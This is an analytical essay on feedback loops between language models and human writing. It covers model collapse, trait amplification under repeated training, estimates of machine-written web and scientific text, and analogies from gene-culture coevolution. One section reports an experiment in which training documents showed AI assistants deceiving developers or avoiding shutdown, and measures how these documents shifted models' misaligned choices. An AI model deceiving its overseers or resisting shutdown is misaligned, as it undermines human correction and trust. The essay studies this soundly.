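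The way a model chooses words can have a similar effect without anyone's approval. Developers often generate text at a low temperature, a setting that makes probable tokens more probable and improbable ones less so. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If the advice depends on a single token, the concert's 20 percent becomes 5.9 percent in the generated text and 0.4 percent a round later. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which also looks for probable continuations, so sampling error was probably not the only cause of the narrowing they observed. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that when generated stories replaced the old ones, error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0.

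| Cause | View that tends to disappear | Effect of more text in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | A rare one, by chance | Slows the loss |
| Low temperature | Whichever is less common | None |
| Approval | Whichever people like less | None |

A developer could tell these causes apart by running the same loop several times. If different views disappear in different runs, sampling error is the likely cause. If the same view disappears every time, the developer could raise the temperature to 1 and then change the raters, to see which change keeps the view from disappearing.

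The cause also affects what a user can infer when advice is missing from a model's output. If sampling error removed the advice to go to the concert, its absence is no evidence against going. If low temperature removed it, its absence shows only that the advice was once less common than the alternatives. If approval removed it, people at least preferred something else, though the debunking argument raises the question of whether their preference tracked anything.

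### Traits and biases over several generations

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, by Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), reports the closest experiment to a test of values. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness, contempt for humanity and a superstitious faith in luck. They trained a series of models, each on its predecessor's output, and had GPT-4o-mini score the strength of the trait out of 100. They counted a trait as amplified if it rose at least 15 points above its initial level in the fourth cycle or later.

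In one set of runs, the models answered questions about personal dilemmas, work and health. Each cycle started from the original model, so a trait could carry over only through the generated answers. Traits usually persisted or faded. Belief in luck grew in a run that began with 24 examples but almost disappeared in one that began with 26. With larger amounts of data, a mystical and effusive style persisted through 20 cycles without growing stronger.

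The results were similar when the models wrote free-form documents, which resemble pretraining text more closely. Traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials. When a trait did grow in these experiments, the writing usually got worse. One model reached nearly the maximum score for belief in luck by answering mostly with lucky emojis.

Roe and colleagues got a different result with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The preferred answer always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original. Traits often grew stronger, sometimes to an extreme, when each cycle continued training the latest model, but mostly did not when each cycle restarted from the original. Wolf and colleagues similarly found that restarting was the safest choice in their experiments on repeated RLHF.

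The contrast probably arises because imitation at best reproduces the examples, while preference training widens the difference between preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answers are slightly more sycophantic, the model can learn to be more sycophantic than any of them. No users judged these answers, so the experiment shows what can happen if people consistently prefer newer models' output, but not whether they do.

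Roe and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which GPT-2's political bias increased over successive rounds of training, without any preference training. GPT-2 is much older and smaller than most of the models Roe and colleagues tested.

Stereotypes may also strengthen before a model's general abilities decline. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. For five rounds, they then had the model generate new biographies and trained it on them. In one version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, and in another, it was given three real biographies and wrote a new one.

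The gap in the table below summarizes how differently the model recognized men's and women's professions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25.

| Round | Gap, continued biographies | MMLU | Gap, new biographies | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
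| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

The gap widened in the first round in both versions, while the MMLU score barely changed. It then stayed wide in one version but returned almost to its starting level in the other, perhaps because that model was losing the ability to recognize professions at all. Training on the human-written biographies had already widened the gap from 10.3 to 13.2, so not all of the bias came from generated text.

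Perplexity did not reveal the problem in this experiment. It fell in every round, which would normally indicate improvement, but the researchers measured it on the text that each model had just trained on. The fall may only mean that the biographies were becoming easier to predict.

### Stable models with fewer opinions

These experiments measured the strength of a planted trait or stereotype, not whether a model still expressed the range of opinions people hold. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that generated data tend to leave out less common perspectives and that each round compounds the loss. There is still no direct evidence about moral views over many generations.

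Models start with a narrower range of moral judgments and values than people. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' judgments of real dilemmas with people's and found close agreement where most people agreed. Where people were divided, the models did not reflect the division, and they relied on a smaller set of values. A model trained on the models' advice would inherit this narrower range even if it copied the advice perfectly.

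Keeping human text in the mix may preserve a minority view in the training data even though the model hardly ever expresses it. Suppose half of the text about promises always comes from people, 20 percent of whom recommend the concert, and the other half comes from the previous model, writing at a temperature of 0.5. Recommendations of the concert settle at about 11 percent of the training text but only 1.4 percent of the model's own advice. The model could still do well on every test of ability.

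A model's answers can stay correct while becoming less varied, as happened in an experiment by Briesch and colleagues cited in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026). Checking answers with a program can also keep a model accurate in mathematics and coding, but it can't restore opinions the model no longer expresses, such as a view about promises.

Using text from several models might help, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports a benefit for knowledge. But the benefit for opinions depends on how much the models differ, and *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) cites evidence that different models give very similar answers to open-ended questions.

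Researchers could test whether moral variety survives by asking each generation of models the same contested moral questions many times and comparing the spread of answers with the spread among people. They would need to record people's answers before the first generation, because the spread among people may also change as they read what the models write.

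## Public writing that absorbs what models say

Fresh human writing keeps a model from degrading under repeated training, but only as long as people keep writing without a model's influence. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, models have written or edited a large share of public text, and people have begun to use words that models use unusually often, even in unscripted conversation. It is harder to find out whether the opinions models express also spread.

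### The model-written share of the web

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, the public archive that OpenAI lists among its training sources. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24 percent of pages contained text that a model had written or revised. That share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

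They relied on detectors, which flag some human writing by mistake and miss some machine writing. If we know how often a detector does each, we can correct its count:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

To measure false alarms, Visokay and colleagues ran their detectors on pages collected before 2022, when almost nothing on the web was machine-written. Their main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5 percent of the English-only pages from that period. In tests, it caught about 72.5 percent of fully machine-written English texts. If it flagged 20 percent of today's pages, the true share of machine-written pages would be (0.20 − 0.045)/(0.725 − 0.045), or about 23 percent. The researchers' own correction combines two detectors and lets the error rates vary with language, length and type of site.

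| Pages in August 2026 | Share with model-written or model-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Addresses ending in .com | 29.5% |
| Addresses ending in .edu | 6.1% |
| Addresses ending in .gov | 5.8% |
| Sites with the best connections to other sites | 11.6% |
| Sites with the worst connections | 27.5% |

The figure for pages without English is the least certain, because the detector caught only 36 percent of machine-written texts in other languages and the test texts came from 2023 models.

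Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) made no such corrections in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* and got a much lower number. They also used Open Pangram, and flagged 10 percent of English pages from July 2026. They flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with Visokay's 4.5 percent, so they probably used a stricter setting, which would also miss more of the lightly edited text. They flagged over a third of pages published after ChatGPT's release, but according to the Pew Research Center's description of the method, that figure covers only the 10 to 15 percent of all pages that have a publication date in their code.

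The share is higher still among newly written articles. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that Graphite ran 55,400 English articles through three detectors and found that models wrote most of the text in about half of new articles. That figure has hardly changed since early 2025. The model-written share of all pages can still rise, because new articles are being added to an archive that people mostly wrote.

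None of these figures measures the model-written share of a training set, because developers filter what they collect. A developer that favoured well-connected sites would take in less machine-written text. The estimates also don't separate pages about moral questions from commercial pages.

### Newspapers and reviews

Newspapers contained less machine-written text than the web as a whole, at least in the summer of 2025. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers through Pangram's commercial detector. It labelled 5.2 percent as machine-written and 4 percent as a mixture of human and machine writing. Some of the researchers work for Pangram, but outsiders have also measured a false-alarm rate of only 0.08 percent. In a sample of 1,000 articles, a rival detector gave the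 same label to 98 percent of those Pangram had labelled "human" and 78 percent of those it had labelled "AI".

The detector flagged 27.7 percent of weather reports as AI-written, but only 4.3 percent of articles about war and 5.3 percent of those about religion. In the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, however, it flagged 4.5 percent of opinion pieces, which often argue about what people ought to do, compared with 0.7 percent of news articles from the same period. Many of the flagged opinion pieces appeared under the names of prominent guests, including senators and Nobel laureates. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles from the larger collection by hand and found that only seven disclosed any use of AI, so readers usually had no way to discount a model's contribution.

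Customer reviews look like a purer record of approval, and models seem to write few of the prominent ones. Pangram's own undated study, *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, covered 30,000 reviews of best-selling products. Readers may also help limit the practice. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025) found that people thought less of Yelp and Amazon reviews that showed signs of AI use. In their experiments, readers also thought less of a review when told that a model had written it, whether or not that was true.

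### Counting words instead of judging texts

Researchers can estimate the number of model-assisted texts without identifying which ones they are. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed the idea from studies of excess deaths, which compare deaths during a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years.

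1. For each of 26,657 words, they calculated the share of biomedical abstracts containing it in each year.
2. They extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict its share in 2024.
3. They subtracted the prediction from the actual share. The word "potential" appeared in 5.2 more abstracts per hundred than expected, and "delves" was 28 times as common as expected.
4. They combined words that models overuse, and counted abstracts containing at least one of them. The excess was 13.5 percentage points.

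If nothing else had made the words more popular, at least 13.5 percent of the abstracts had gone through a model. The true share was higher, because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of the words, and some edited abstracts would have contained them anyway.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the excess words were nearly all content words, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024 they were nearly all style words, mostly verbs and adjectives. The count therefore shows a change in how scientists wrote, but little about what they concluded.

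Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, turned the lower bound into an estimate. Let β be the share of papers written with a model's help, q the share of all papers containing a word, and p_human and p_model the shares among unaided and assisted papers. Then

q = (1 − β) × p_human + β × p_model

Nobody knows p_model, but it can't exceed 1, so

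β ≥ (q − p_human)/(1 − p_human)

In December 2025, half of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33 percent. Even if every abstract written with a model's help contained the word, at least 0.17/0.67, or 25 percent, must have had such help. With a large enough set of words, nearly every assisted paper contains at least one, so this lower bound comes close to the true share. In simulations, the estimate was never off by more than two percentage points. For full biomedical papers in December 2025, the estimated share written with a model's help was 89 percent.

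*More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) gives similar figures for astronomy: 54 percent in 2025 and 87 percent in the first half of 2026. The figures for both fields include papers whose authors used a model only to correct their English. Most astronomers who declare such help say they used it for this purpose.

In passages of equal length, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of model use in 68 percent of discussion sections, where authors interpret their results, and 32 percent of methods sections. They also found that authors in countries where English isn't the main language, who used the marker words much less before 2023, now use them about as often as native speakers. It may be worth accepting a more uniform style so that more people can publish in a second language.

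The method becomes unreliable if people change their own vocabulary. The estimate would be too high if authors started using a model's words when writing without its help, and too low if they deleted those words to avoid suspicion.

### From the screen into speech

People pick up words that models use. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for these words in unscripted conversation, where speakers can't paste in a model's text. The current version of their study covers 824,634 podcast episodes, which they selected with a program trained to recognize spontaneous speech.

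Researchers compared each word that ChatGPT favours with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other words whose popularity had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release. Twelve to 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44 percent more science and technology podcast episodes than its control. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly, while only two clearly declined. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released in earlier years, they found no such pattern.

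An experiment with 496 people tested whether people pick up a chatbot's words by talking to it. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to prefer one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

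Use of "delve" then peaked around mid-2024 and fell. In the last six months of the data, it was 15 percent below its control in science podcasts and 35 percent below in a general sample. By then the press had made the word famous as a sign of AI, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed popular.

Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language is no longer an independent anchor for training. Strictly speaking they are right, since a person who writes alone in 2026 may still use words learned from a chatbot. But people lose nothing by saying "mug" instead of "cup", and they may resist a chatbot's opinions, such as the view that small promises are negotiable, more than its words. If they did absorb that view, though, it might not be corrected the way the fashion for "delve" was. People could avoid "delve" because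 they had learned where it came from, but they would struggle to recognize the view as a chatbot's because plenty of people already held it before there were chatbots.

### Whether meaning moves with style

A model can change a text's meaning while improving its wording. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini. About half of those 55 used it only for information or advice, or not at all, and the rest had it write much of the essay.

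Essays by heavy users of language models were 68.9 percent more likely to stay neutral on the question than essays written without a model. The heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as other participants were with theirs.

The researchers randomly assigned access to the model but not heavy use of it, which weakens the comparison. People with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let a model write for them. A second test avoids this problem. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 students wrote essays about self-driving cars and revised them after an expert's comments. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the same comments to three models.

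The students' revisions were small and varied. The models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, even when they were told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A model editing the grammar changed this to a claim that the country was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently, so the student's objection became a point about timing. The models also used 31 to 56 percent fewer pronouns when told to make minimal changes, and favoured statistics and logic where people had drawn on their own experience.

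The researchers measured these changes with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts have similar numbers. Embeddings reflect style as well as meaning, so a more formal tone could explain part of the common direction. The altered conclusions are clearer evidence, but the paper gives examples without counting how often they occurred.

The missing pronouns could matter as much as the altered conclusions for a model that learns about promises from public text. "I went to the concert, and my brother didn't ask me for anything again for a year" is evidence of what happens when someone breaks a promise. "Breaking commitments can affect relationships" loses most of that evidence, and thousands of different stories could be reduced to the same sentence.

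Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 unaided posts about promises take no side, and that a model largely writes a quarter of all posts. If the model's posts are 68.9 percent more likely to take no side, the total rises to about 23 in 100. The change is small, but the next model would learn the higher share as a fact about what people think, and its neutral advice would go into the next round of posts.

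Abdulhai and colleagues also cite earlier work, including a study by Doshi and Hauser in which people who wrote with a model produced more similar texts. Using a model can benefit each writer but harm the group. They also cite a study by Hao and colleagues in which scientists who used AI published more and gained more citations, while science as a whole covered fewer topics. According to a summary by AI Directory, Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written web pages were more cheerful and less varied in their ideas.

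A model's help doesn't always have this effect. In the essay experiment, people who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays about as varied as the unaided group's. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of limited help, which took place at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. For some of the papers and reviewers, the organizers decided at random whether reviewers could use a model. Those with permission could ask it to explain a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the paper.

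| | Model banned | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who said they used a model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Average score given | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |

The first row comes from a later survey of reviewers who chose to respond. Even so, model use evidently differed much more between the groups than their verdicts, which were nearly the same. Abdulhai and colleagues did find a difference in scores at another conference, ICLR 2026, where they compared a fully machine-written review with a human one for each of about 9,000 papers. The machine-written reviews scored papers a full point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance.

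These findings are compatible if the effect depends on whether people let a model make the judgment for them. The ICLR reviewers had let a model write the whole review, which the ICML rules forbade. Alternatively, reviewers who do this may be more lenient to begin with. The ICML result also concerns average verdicts, which could stay the same while the reasons behind them became more alike.

### Stories about AI that change later AI

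Public text also describes how AI systems behave, in news reports, research papers and science fiction. A model trained on these descriptions may learn how an AI typically behaves and then behave that way itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on text that differed only in its content about AI.

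The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to write 4,174 questions based on articles and textbooks about AI safety. In each, an AI assistant must choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. For the questions based on articles, other models wrote millions of documents, including mock news reports, lectures and stories, in which an AI faced a similar choice. The AI chose well in one set of documents and badly in the other, and each set made up about 1 percent of one model's training text. No documents covered the textbook questions, so the researchers could test whether the effect carried over to new situations.

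| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about bad conduct | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about good conduct | 9% | 6% |

Documents about good conduct had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the textbook questions, while the effect of documents about bad conduct was small and didn't carry over. Removing existing text about AI helped, which is better evidence that such text does harm, though the filter took out neutral discussion as well as stories about villainous machines.

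All four models then received the same further training on example conversations and preference data. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about good conduct still chose badly only 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The model trained on extra documents about bad conduct now did better than the ordinary model, perhaps because later training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has already learned to represent.

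Adding good examples probably worked better than filtering because many of the examples show the AI considering the misaligned action and explaining why it won't take it. A model trained on filtered text has seen few such situations, so it has learned little about how to handle them. Combining the two methods worked about as well as adding examples alone. Developers can also add the examples late in pretraining. When they appeared only in the last 1 percent, the model chose badly 15.2 percent of the time after further training, compared with 13.2 percent when they were present throughout. Average scores on tests of general ability dropped by 2 to 4 points.

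The experiment tested small models on multiple-choice questions, and a model's choice between two options may differ from what it does in a long task with real tools. The experiment also covers only half of the feedback loop, because nobody wrote about how the trained models behaved and then trained new models on that writing.

The full loop could amplify whichever conduct public text overstates, good or bad, as an invented example shows. Suppose that each new model's rate of misconduct is 5 percent, for reasons unrelated to what it has read, plus half the rate at which public text shows AI misbehaving. If writers describe models accurately, misconduct settles at 10 percent. If they show misconduct 1.8 times as often as it happens, because it makes a better story, the successor to a model with a 10 percent rate has a 14 percent rate, and the rate climbs toward 50 percent over later models.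 If a developer then adds enough accounts of good conduct to halve the share of bad ones, misconduct falls back to about 9 percent.

People can also deliberately influence what models learn. Some training documents about good conduct came from a group called Hyperstition, which curated hundreds of thousands of such stories. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* reports an experiment in which people who believed they were helping to train an AI more often turned down unfair offers of money, at their own expense, because they wanted to teach it fairness. They continued to do so after the AI was no longer involved.

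Whoever supplies the text has to decide what counts as good conduct. Tice and colleagues leave that question open, and note that people with bad intentions could use the same technique to train a model toward their own values. In their experiment, the definition of good conduct came largely from earlier models. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions and the acceptable and unacceptable options, and models from OpenAI, Google and others wrote most of the documents that taught the new model which to choose.

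## Gene-culture coevolution as a comparison

Human genes and customs have influenced each other for thousands of years, much as language models and the people who train them now do. Biologists who study this process, called gene-culture coevolution, ask how culture affects which genes spread and how genes affect which customs spread. Outside conditions constrain some of the feedback loops they have analysed, while others can end almost anywhere, depending on where they start.

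### Customs that change which genes spread

In *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman developed a mathematical theory of how customs and skills pass between people by non-genetic means, using ideas from biology such as mutation, selection and random drift. Rogers (1988), in *Does biology constrain culture*, notes that Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman did not let genes and culture evolve at the same time. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson did in 1985, although some of their conclusions still came from models in which genes and culture evolved separately.

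Kevin Laland, John Odling-Smee and Marcus Feldman connect this work with niche construction, in which organisms alter the environment that selects them and their descendants. *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating* lists earthworms that aerate the soil and beavers that build dams as standard examples. A young beaver grows up beside a pond that earlier beavers made, so natural selection favours beavers that do well in ponds. Human customs can likewise alter selection on genes or on other customs.

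Biologists disagree about how much the idea of niche construction adds. *The Niche Construction Perspective* contrasts a standard account, which treats a custom such as dairy farming as a background condition for natural selection, with the view that the custom is itself an evolutionary cause. For a feedback loop, this dispute matters less than whether genes and culture affect each other. *Not by Selection Alone* points out that many definitions of gene-culture coevolution no longer require this mutual influence, only that culture change the selection of genes.

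### Milk, famine and disease

The best-known example is the ability to digest milk. Babies break down lactose, the sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase. Most people make much less of it as adults, but some inherit a gene variant that keeps production going. The variant is common in many populations with a long history of dairying and almost absent where people kept no animals for milk. The usual explanation is a circle:

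1. People kept animals and began to drink their milk.
2. Adults who could digest lactose got more nourishment from milk and left more surviving children, so the variant spread.
3. As more adults could digest milk, the population came to rely on it more.
4. This reliance increased the variant's advantage.

Evershed and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*. They compiled 6,899 animal fat residues from pottery at 554 archaeological sites, which show where and when people used milk, and compared them with ancient DNA from almost 1,800 people. If the explanation were right, the lactase persistence variant should have spread fastest where people used the most milk. But milk use explained the variant's spread no better than a constant selective advantage did, and simulations suggested that the method would have detected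 a link if there were one. Milk use was also widespread in Europe from the beginning of farming, thousands of years before the variant became common.

Modern data also fit the third step poorly. Among 333,000 British adults, 92 percent of those without the variant mainly used cow's milk, compared with 93 percent of those with it. In China, where most adults lack the variant, milk consumption has grown more than 25-fold in fifty years.

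Evershed and colleagues propose that the variant mattered mainly during famine and disease. Milk does little harm to healthy adults who can't digest lactose, but the diarrhoea it causes can kill someone who is already starving or ill. The researchers used population fluctuations as a rough indicator of famine and settlement density as a rough indicator of disease. The genetic data were 689 times more probable if the variant's advantage followed population fluctuations than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable if it followed settlement density. These ratios only rank the explanations the researchers tested. An advantage that varied with sunlight also fit the data better than a constant one. This is consistent with an older theory that milk made up for a lack of vitamin D in dark regions, but sunlight varies with latitude, as do many other things.

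Milk digestion is therefore a good example of culture changing which genes spread, but a doubtful example of a complete loop. On either explanation, selection depended on something other than people's opinions. A child's survival in a famine, for example, did not depend on how highly her neighbours thought of milk. On Evershed's account, the variant would have had little advantage if lactose had been harmless even to the starving, so its spread depended on a fact about human bodies.

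An outside check of this kind can be hard to notice because it may have almost no effect in good years. Similarly, the advice that small promises are negotiable might seem harmless until someone who has followed it for years falls ill and needs help. The check also selects only for survival, so a habit of hoarding food while the neighbours starve could pass it just as the ability to digest milk could.

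### A preference that nothing corrects

In sexual selection, mating preferences can themselves evolve. In 1915 the biologist Ronald Fisher began to work out why females in some species prefer males with extravagant ornaments, such as very long tails, that make survival harder. Females who like long tails mate with long-tailed males, and their offspring tend to inherit genes for both the tail and the preference. When long tails spread, the preference spreads with them, which makes long tails even more successful. Fisher thought that both could grow faster and faster, a process known as runaway selection.

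According to Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, nobody could confirm this mathematically until Lande (1981) did. The model is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose that males survive best with a tail of 10 centimetres, that females choose males whose tails are close to some preferred length, and that survival and female choice pull equally hard. Tails then settle halfway between 10 centimetres and the preferred length:

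| Length females prefer | Length at which tails settle |
|---|---|
| 10 cm | 10 cm |
| 20 cm | 15 cm |
| 40 cm | 25 cm |

Each row is an equilibrium. A male with a slightly longer tail than average gains in mates what he loses in survival, and nothing changes the preference, because Lande assumed that a female has equally many offspring whichever male she picks. On a graph of preference against tail length, the equilibria form a line:

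preferred length = (1 + a) × tail length − a × best length for survival

Here a is the strength of natural selection on tails divided by the strength of female choice, so it is 1 in the example. Lande and Arnold (1985) explain in *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism* that a balance is possible at any tail length, however bad for survival, because no selection acts directly on the preference. Mark Kirkpatrick's 1982 model made the same assumption.

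The effect of a disturbance depends on how closely the genes for tail length and preference are associated. Suppose tails are 15 centimetres long and chance raises the preferred length from 20 to 21. If each extra centimetre of tail brings one extra centimetre of preference, the population settles at a new point on the line, with tails of 16 centimetres and a preference for 22. If it brings three, females prefer 24 by the time tails reach 16. That preference would balance tails of 17, but when tails reach 17 females prefer 27, and the gap keeps widening. In general, the line is unstable if each extra centimetre of tail brings more than 1 + a extra centimetres of preference.

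Mead and Arnold suspect that stable outcomes are more common in nature, because a runaway needs more extreme genetic values. But even when the line is stable, two populations that start in different places can stop at different points on it, and chance can then move either of them along it.

The earlier calculation about strictness has the same structure. When raters kept every shift in their opinions, any position on the scale where they and the model agreed was an equilibrium, so the outcome depended on the starting point. When the shifts faded between rounds, even slowly, the only equilibrium was the raters' original view.

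Something similar happens in biology when choosy females have slightly fewer offspring, for example because they spend longer searching for a mate. Natural selection then acts on the preference as well as on the tail. CSHL Press' textbook supplement *Evolution of Female Preferences* explains that even slight selection of this kind moves a population along a stable line to whichever preference serves females best. But the male trait can still be worse for survival than it might be, and Mead and Arnold cite models in which preference and ornament run away or cycle endlessly even when choosy females have fewer offspring.

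Approval-trained values may therefore depend on how much a mistaken preference harms the person who holds it. A contractor who prefers bad advice about a stranger's promise loses nothing by it, but a user who follows the advice may lose her brother's trust, and that loss could correct her preference. This is a reason to value users' approval over contractors', although users are also the ones a model can flatter.

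Raters and models have no genes in common, but runaway selection can happen without a genetic link. *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations* describes how it can start when choosers adjust their preferences to their social environment. Moore, McGlothlin and Wolf (2021), in *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition*, find that fights between males can also cause it, without any female preference. They argue that in both cases the social environment evolves and is itself the source of selection. Users are such an environment if their tastes follow a chatbot's outputs and they then pick among those outputs.

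### What a chain of learners remembers

When models train on earlier models' text and nobody judges it, there may be no preference to drive a runaway process. This resembles what language researchers call iterated learning, in which each person learns a language from the previous learner's sentences and then produces sentences for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what such chains converge to.

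Their learners start with a prior, meaning the probability they give each hypothesis before seeing any data, and update it by Bayes' rule. Suppose the hypotheses are that promises are binding and that they are negotiable. Every learner has a prior of 70 percent for "binding" and reads one essay by the previous learner, which reflects its author's view 80 percent of the time. After an essay that calls promises binding, the probability of that hypothesis is

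(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.90

After an essay that calls them negotiable, a learner gives "binding" a probability of about 0.37. The learner then samples a view using that probability and adopts "binding" about 37 percent of the time.

| Learner in the chain | Chance of "binding" if the first author thought so | Chance of "binding" if the first author thought promises negotiable |
|---|---|---|
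| 1st | 80% | 48% |
| 2nd | 73% | 63% |
| 3rd | 71% | 68% |
| 5th | 70% | 70% |

By the fifth learner, nobody could tell what the first author thought. Griffiths and Kalish proved that chains of sampling learners converge on the learners' prior, whatever the first data were. Passing on more essays slows the convergence but does not change where it ends. Kalish and colleagues (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, confirmed the prediction with people who learned a relation between two quantities from one another.

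The result changes if learners always adopt the more probable view. With a prior of 70 percent, each learner in the example believes the essay, and the chain ends up at "binding" half the time. With a prior of 90 percent, an essay on the other side can't change anyone's mind, so everyone from the first reader onward thinks promises are binding. Griffiths and Kalish call a view that no later learner abandons a sink. If there are several sinks, the starting point matters again, because the chain stays in whichever one it enters first.

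A language model's nearest equivalent to a prior is whatever it brings to new text, including its design, its training method and anything it learned in pretraining. In a long chain of models, that could matter more than the human writing at the beginning. This may partly explain why planted traits mostly faded or persisted without growing when Roe and colleagues restarted every cycle from the same original model. The comparison is loose, because developers don't train models by Bayes' rule and a low temperature is closer to choosing the most probable view than to sampling. If learners also observe the world for themselves, the world affects where the chain ends, and iterated learning has an outside check too.

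Genetic drift is a loss of variety by chance alone. Each of N animals carries two copies of a gene, so there are 2N copies in the population. If we pick two copies at random from the next generation, there is a 1/(2N) chance that both come from the same parental copy and are therefore identical. If variety means the chance that two random copies differ, then in each generation

new variety = old variety × (1 − 1/(2N))

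When models are retrained repeatedly, opinions disappear by the same rule, with texts in place of gene copies. The formula also shows how much variety a brief bottleneck can remove. A population that falls to five animals loses a tenth of its variety in one generation, while a population of a million would take about 210,000 generations to lose as much.

### Matching the parts

A comparison between gene-culture coevolution and model training might match the parts like this:

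| Gene-culture coevolution | Training of language models |
|---|---|
| Genes | A model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts |
| Culture | Raters' opinions and public text |
| Survival and reproduction | Approval of answers and of whole models |
| A generation | A new version of the model |

The best-known work on machines and cultural evolution doesn't use the first row. In 2023 Brinkmann and colleagues introduced the term "machine culture". As *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarizes their argument, machines now change all three basic processes of cultural evolution. They create new variants, chatbots pass ideas on, and recommender systems affect whom people learn from. *Technohybridism* (2026) applies this to language and treats machine-written text as variation from which people and institutions select. *Social physics in the age of artificial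 intelligence* (2026) adds that human preferences also shape how machines behave.

On this view a model is part of culture, more like a library than a genome. This seems more accurate, because a model's weights largely summarize what people have written. But the choice makes little difference to the comparison, because niche construction includes customs that change the conditions for other customs, and neither the line of equilibria nor iterated learning requires one side of the loop to be biological.

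Speed is a more serious difference. Across their whole sample, Evershed and colleagues estimate the milk variant's advantage at 1.1 to 1.7 percent per generation of 28 years. At 1.4 percent, the odds of carrying the variant double in about 50 generations, or 1,400 years. In the earlier curation example, where users only slightly preferred the advice to keep a promise, the odds doubled in less than four rounds of training. People's habits also changed faster than their genes, since they took up dairying long before their genes adapted to it. With language models, people are the slower side, because a company can retrain a model several times before most people's opinions about promises have moved. That may help people keep their values, since in the example with drifting tastes, users whose tastes changed slowly had time to change the model.

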